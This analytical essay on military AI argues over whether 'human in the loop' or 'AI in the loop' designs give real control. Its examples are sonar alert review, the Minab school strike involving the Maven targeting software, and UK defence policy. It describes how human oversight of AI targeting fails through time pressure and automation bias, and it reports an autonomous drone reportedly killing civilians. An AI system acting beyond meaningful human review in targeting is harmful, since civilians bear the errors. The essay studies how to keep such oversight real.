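Mind Foundry made its case in two unsigned, undated articles. The second mentions Apple's recent announcement that it would add ChatGPT to its phones. Apple made that announcement in June 2024, when Mullins was Mind Foundry's chief executive.

According to Mind Foundry's *AI in the Loop*, "human in the loop" began as an engineering term for people's role in setting up, tuning and testing a model. As the phrase spread, it came to suggest that a person had ultimate control, an impression the company calls "often-illusory". In practice, it says, the machine makes a prediction, the person takes it into account, and the interaction is superficial at best.

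Mind Foundry would start from the work people already do and add AI where it helps. It uses the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making. A sonar crew would observe by listening, orient by working out what the sounds are, decide whether to pursue a contact, and then act. Software could sort the recordings, compare them with known ships, lay out the options and review the results afterwards, but the crew would still make the decision.

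The second article, Mind Foundry's *Designing Systems with AI in the Loop*, is more practical. It argues that a designer who started from scratch would lose the trust of sonar operators and much of what they have learned in about a century of analysing underwater sound. This is a sensible argument about getting software adopted, but it has less to do with ethics. It also suits Mind Foundry, which adds software to other firms' equipment.

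The ethical argument comes mainly from Mind Foundry co-founder Stephen Roberts, quoted in the first article. He says that many high-stakes fields require "people to be the responsible agents, not AI", so AI should support the human chain of command by adding speed and capacity when there is too much data to handle. Mullins is not known to have put it this way.

### Two premises

Mind Foundry conflates two reasons for keeping people in charge. One is that machines lack the empathy and understanding of context that war requires. The other is Roberts's point that responsibility must rest with people.

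The first reason has become weaker. Mind Foundry expected training data to run out eventually, and warned that training AI on AI-generated data could hold back progress. Models have since improved a great deal, including at long tasks and at problems unlike those in their training data. They may still feel nothing, but they do not need feelings to predict how a crowd will react to a strike. Empathy matters more as a motive than for prediction. A soldier who recoils from killing may refuse an unlawful order, and it is not clear that software would, or that its owners would want it to.

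Roberts's reason applies however capable the machine is, because a court can try a commander but not a computer program. However, his point does not require a person to approve every output. An officer who orders a minefield laid at sea is responsible for what the mines do, without approving each explosion. Responsibility does seem to require that somebody with authority understood how the system was likely to behave and chose to use it.

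The two reasons could eventually conflict. If software became much better than people at telling a warship from a ferry, its ability would be a reason to let it decide, but somebody would still have to answer for the result.

### The operator's 33 seconds

The two arrangements can be compared using the hypothetical sonar detector described earlier, which raised about 109 alerts from 10,000 sounds. Suppose one operator has an hour to deal with the alerts.

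With a human in the loop, the detector raises alerts and the operator has 33 seconds to approve or reject each one. With AI in the loop, the operator looks for submarines and the detector picks out the 109 sounds most likely to matter, which also leaves 33 seconds for each. Diagrams of the two arrangements would look different, but the operator could be using the same screen in both.

The operator could not go back to listening to every sound either. Playing all 10,000 in an hour would leave about a third of a second for each, so the operator would probably not catch a submarine that the detector had missed.

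Mind Foundry partly concedes the problem, warning that faster information "might create a similar overload". Its home page nevertheless advertises "Machine-speed decision support". Faster software gives people more time to think only if their commanders do not respond by demanding more decisions. The monitoring group Airwars expects commanders to demand more. Its *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated account of a fictional attack, describes analysts who cannot process data at the speed that armed forces want, so the forces rely more on AI and human oversight shrinks.

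"AI in the loop" could make a real difference if designers took the phrase literally. For example, operators might record their own judgement of a sound before seeing the detector's result, and practise working with the detector switched off. But a buyer would have to ask for those features, and could ask for them just as easily in a system labelled "human in the loop".

### What control requires

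An American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killed at least 157 people, most of them children, on 28 February 2026. The school stood beside a naval medical facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been part of the site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Drone Wars UK is a campaign group that opposes military AI, though much of its account comes from a Bloomberg News investigation.

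American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence, proposes targets and recommends weapons. Accounts differ on how far the AI was to blame. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error. Defenders of the technology blame the people who supplied the data. More than six months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its own findings.

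People were in the loop. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days, when similar work in earlier conflicts had taken weeks or months. Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, and some relied on it too much. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Maven was also, roughly, an example of AI in the loop. Armed forces kept and checked target lists long before they had AI, and Maven added software to that work, but fitting AI into a human process did not protect the school.

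Real control requires enough time to review each target, which depends on the number of targets and reviewers as well as the deadline. One team working around the clock for three days would have about four minutes for each of a thousand targets, while ten teams splitting them would have about 43. A commander who cannot find more reviewers can allow more time for each target by approving fewer of them.

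Reviewers also need information that the machine has not filtered. Satellite images of Minab showed brightly painted walls and sports facilities. A reviewer who looked only at the old intelligence file would have missed the mistake, because the file contained it.

Finally, reviewers need the power to refuse a strike. That power is of very little use if a strike goes ahead when the reviewer says nothing, or if refusals need a written justification and approvals do not. Setting a goal for the number of targets has a similar effect. According to UK Defence Journal, a 2026 paper from RUSI, a London defence think tank, warns that chasing such numbers "risks excising the human perceptions, judgements, reactions and ingenuity" that winning a war requires.

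Armed forces could test how well human reviewers catch AI errors by adding known errors to exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. In the used-car experiment described earlier, people rejected only about 40% of the AI's wrong advice, and a military check that worked no better would miss about six errors in ten.

The law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military, and forbids them from ever targeting civilians. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* sets out the argument that these duties require human judgement. That may be too strong, since software might one day confirm a target more reliably than a tired officer. But when commanders have days to prepare and recent photographs to look at, checking the target should be feasible.

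### When approval takes too long

In *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), published by the British AI security laboratory LASR, Stuart Nelson of the innovation company Plexal argues that human checks cannot be the main way to make military AI safe. He considers them necessary for now, but thinks people may be too slow to supervise systems that assess, decide and act on their own, and cannot catch faults they cannot see. Nelson would make human review one part of a wider programme of testing and robust design, with systems that pass decisions to people "only when it truly matters". But the system would have to identify those decisions itself, and it may fail to do so if it has misread the situation.

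Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The argument against human approval is strongest in defence against incoming weapons. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second, first detected 20 kilometres away, will arrive in 20 seconds. If a sailor needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the ship can respond to only one missile in that time. Its captain has to exercise control earlier, by deciding when to switch the system on, what it may fire at and for how long. This seems acceptable where the targets are distinctive and there are few civilians nearby.

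Some defensive tasks are slower. POST, Parliament's research office, describes a hypothetical example from the MOD in which a Royal Navy ship detects drones approaching an island base and destroys some of them. Digital systems send data on the rest to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. Whether they could confirm it properly would depend on the number of drones and their distance.

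The Minab strike did not need the speed that missile defence does, because the school was not moving and posed no threat. The time pressure came from the pace the attackers chose for their campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Attackers who choose their own pace cannot reasonably use it as an excuse for dropping the check.

### British policy before 2026

Since 2022, the MOD has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons. The phrase could cover both the ship's captain and the decision-makers at headquarters, but it sets no minimum level of involvement.

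The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which reported in December 2023, urged the government to "proceed with caution". According to Computer Weekly's summary, the government replied that its approach was already cautious throughout. Outsiders cannot easily test that claim while the MOD decides case by case what each context requires. The later testing rules in JSP 936 make the policy more concrete, but they do not set a minimum level of human involvement for weapons in general.

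In 2024 the government told the United Nations that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that no state should. The statement, quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, defines such weapons as those that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. The quoted phrase is vague, so a drone that chose its own target within an area and time limit set by a commander might not count as fully autonomous.

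### Pressure to loosen the policy

In late May 2026, armed forces minister Al Carns told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain also needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. He said this was consistent with government policy and that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

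Carns is probably right that the policy allows it, which shows how loose the policy is. His reason is less convincing, because an enemy's indifference to human control does not show that Britain would fight better without it. Speed is a better reason, and so is jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its operator.

Jamming can also make autonomy more dangerous. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility accidentally hit one in Latvia, which Ukraine blamed on Russian electronic interference. Western officials said one theory among the Latvian military was that jamming had confused the drones and they had locked on to the wrong site by themselves. Cole and Wilkinson write that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine.

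Jessica Dorsey, an international law specialist at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions could put "significant pressure" on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians. The newspaper reports that legal experts know of no British commitment that explicitly bans doing so. In February, the government began reviewing the rules for uncrewed and autonomous military systems, saying the rules needed to suit the current threat.

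The government Carns spoke for has since changed. By September, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting was the third defence secretary that summer, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Carns's remarks are therefore better evidence of a debate inside the MOD than of current government policy.

The spending plans are more definite. The Defence Investment Plan, published in the summer, includes over £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors with weapons. General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired officer who helped to write the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July that AI would manage the web's data "supervised by clever people". Among other things, the AI would rank targets and assign them to weapons. He is describing decision support, but if the web produces targets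 as quickly as its supporters hope, the supervisors will face the same problem as the sonar operator.

Taskforce RAID, short for Rapid AI Delivery, is meant to bring such tools into service sooner. Knighton, the head of the armed forces, announced it in June in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*. Its first jobs include processing intelligence and helping to write military plans, according to the UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Avoiding slow purchasing procedures could do a lot of good, especially for small suppliers, but skipping the tests in JSP 936 would be riskier because a fast rollout leaves users less time to discover a system's faults themselves.

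Drone Wars UK reports that the MOD has also replaced its AI ethics advisory panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", and complains that the ministry prefers experts to ethics. The new name is weak evidence of that preference, because the group could include ethicists and could have more influence than the old panel did. It would be more worrying if nobody in the group had the job of objecting to a system before the MOD bought it.

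Cole and Wilkinson want the government to make testing mandatory and to be more open about how it deploys military AI. One useful step would be to record how long reviewers spend on each AI recommendation and how many they reject. Publishing those figures might help an enemy, but the MOD could show them to the Defence Committee in private.
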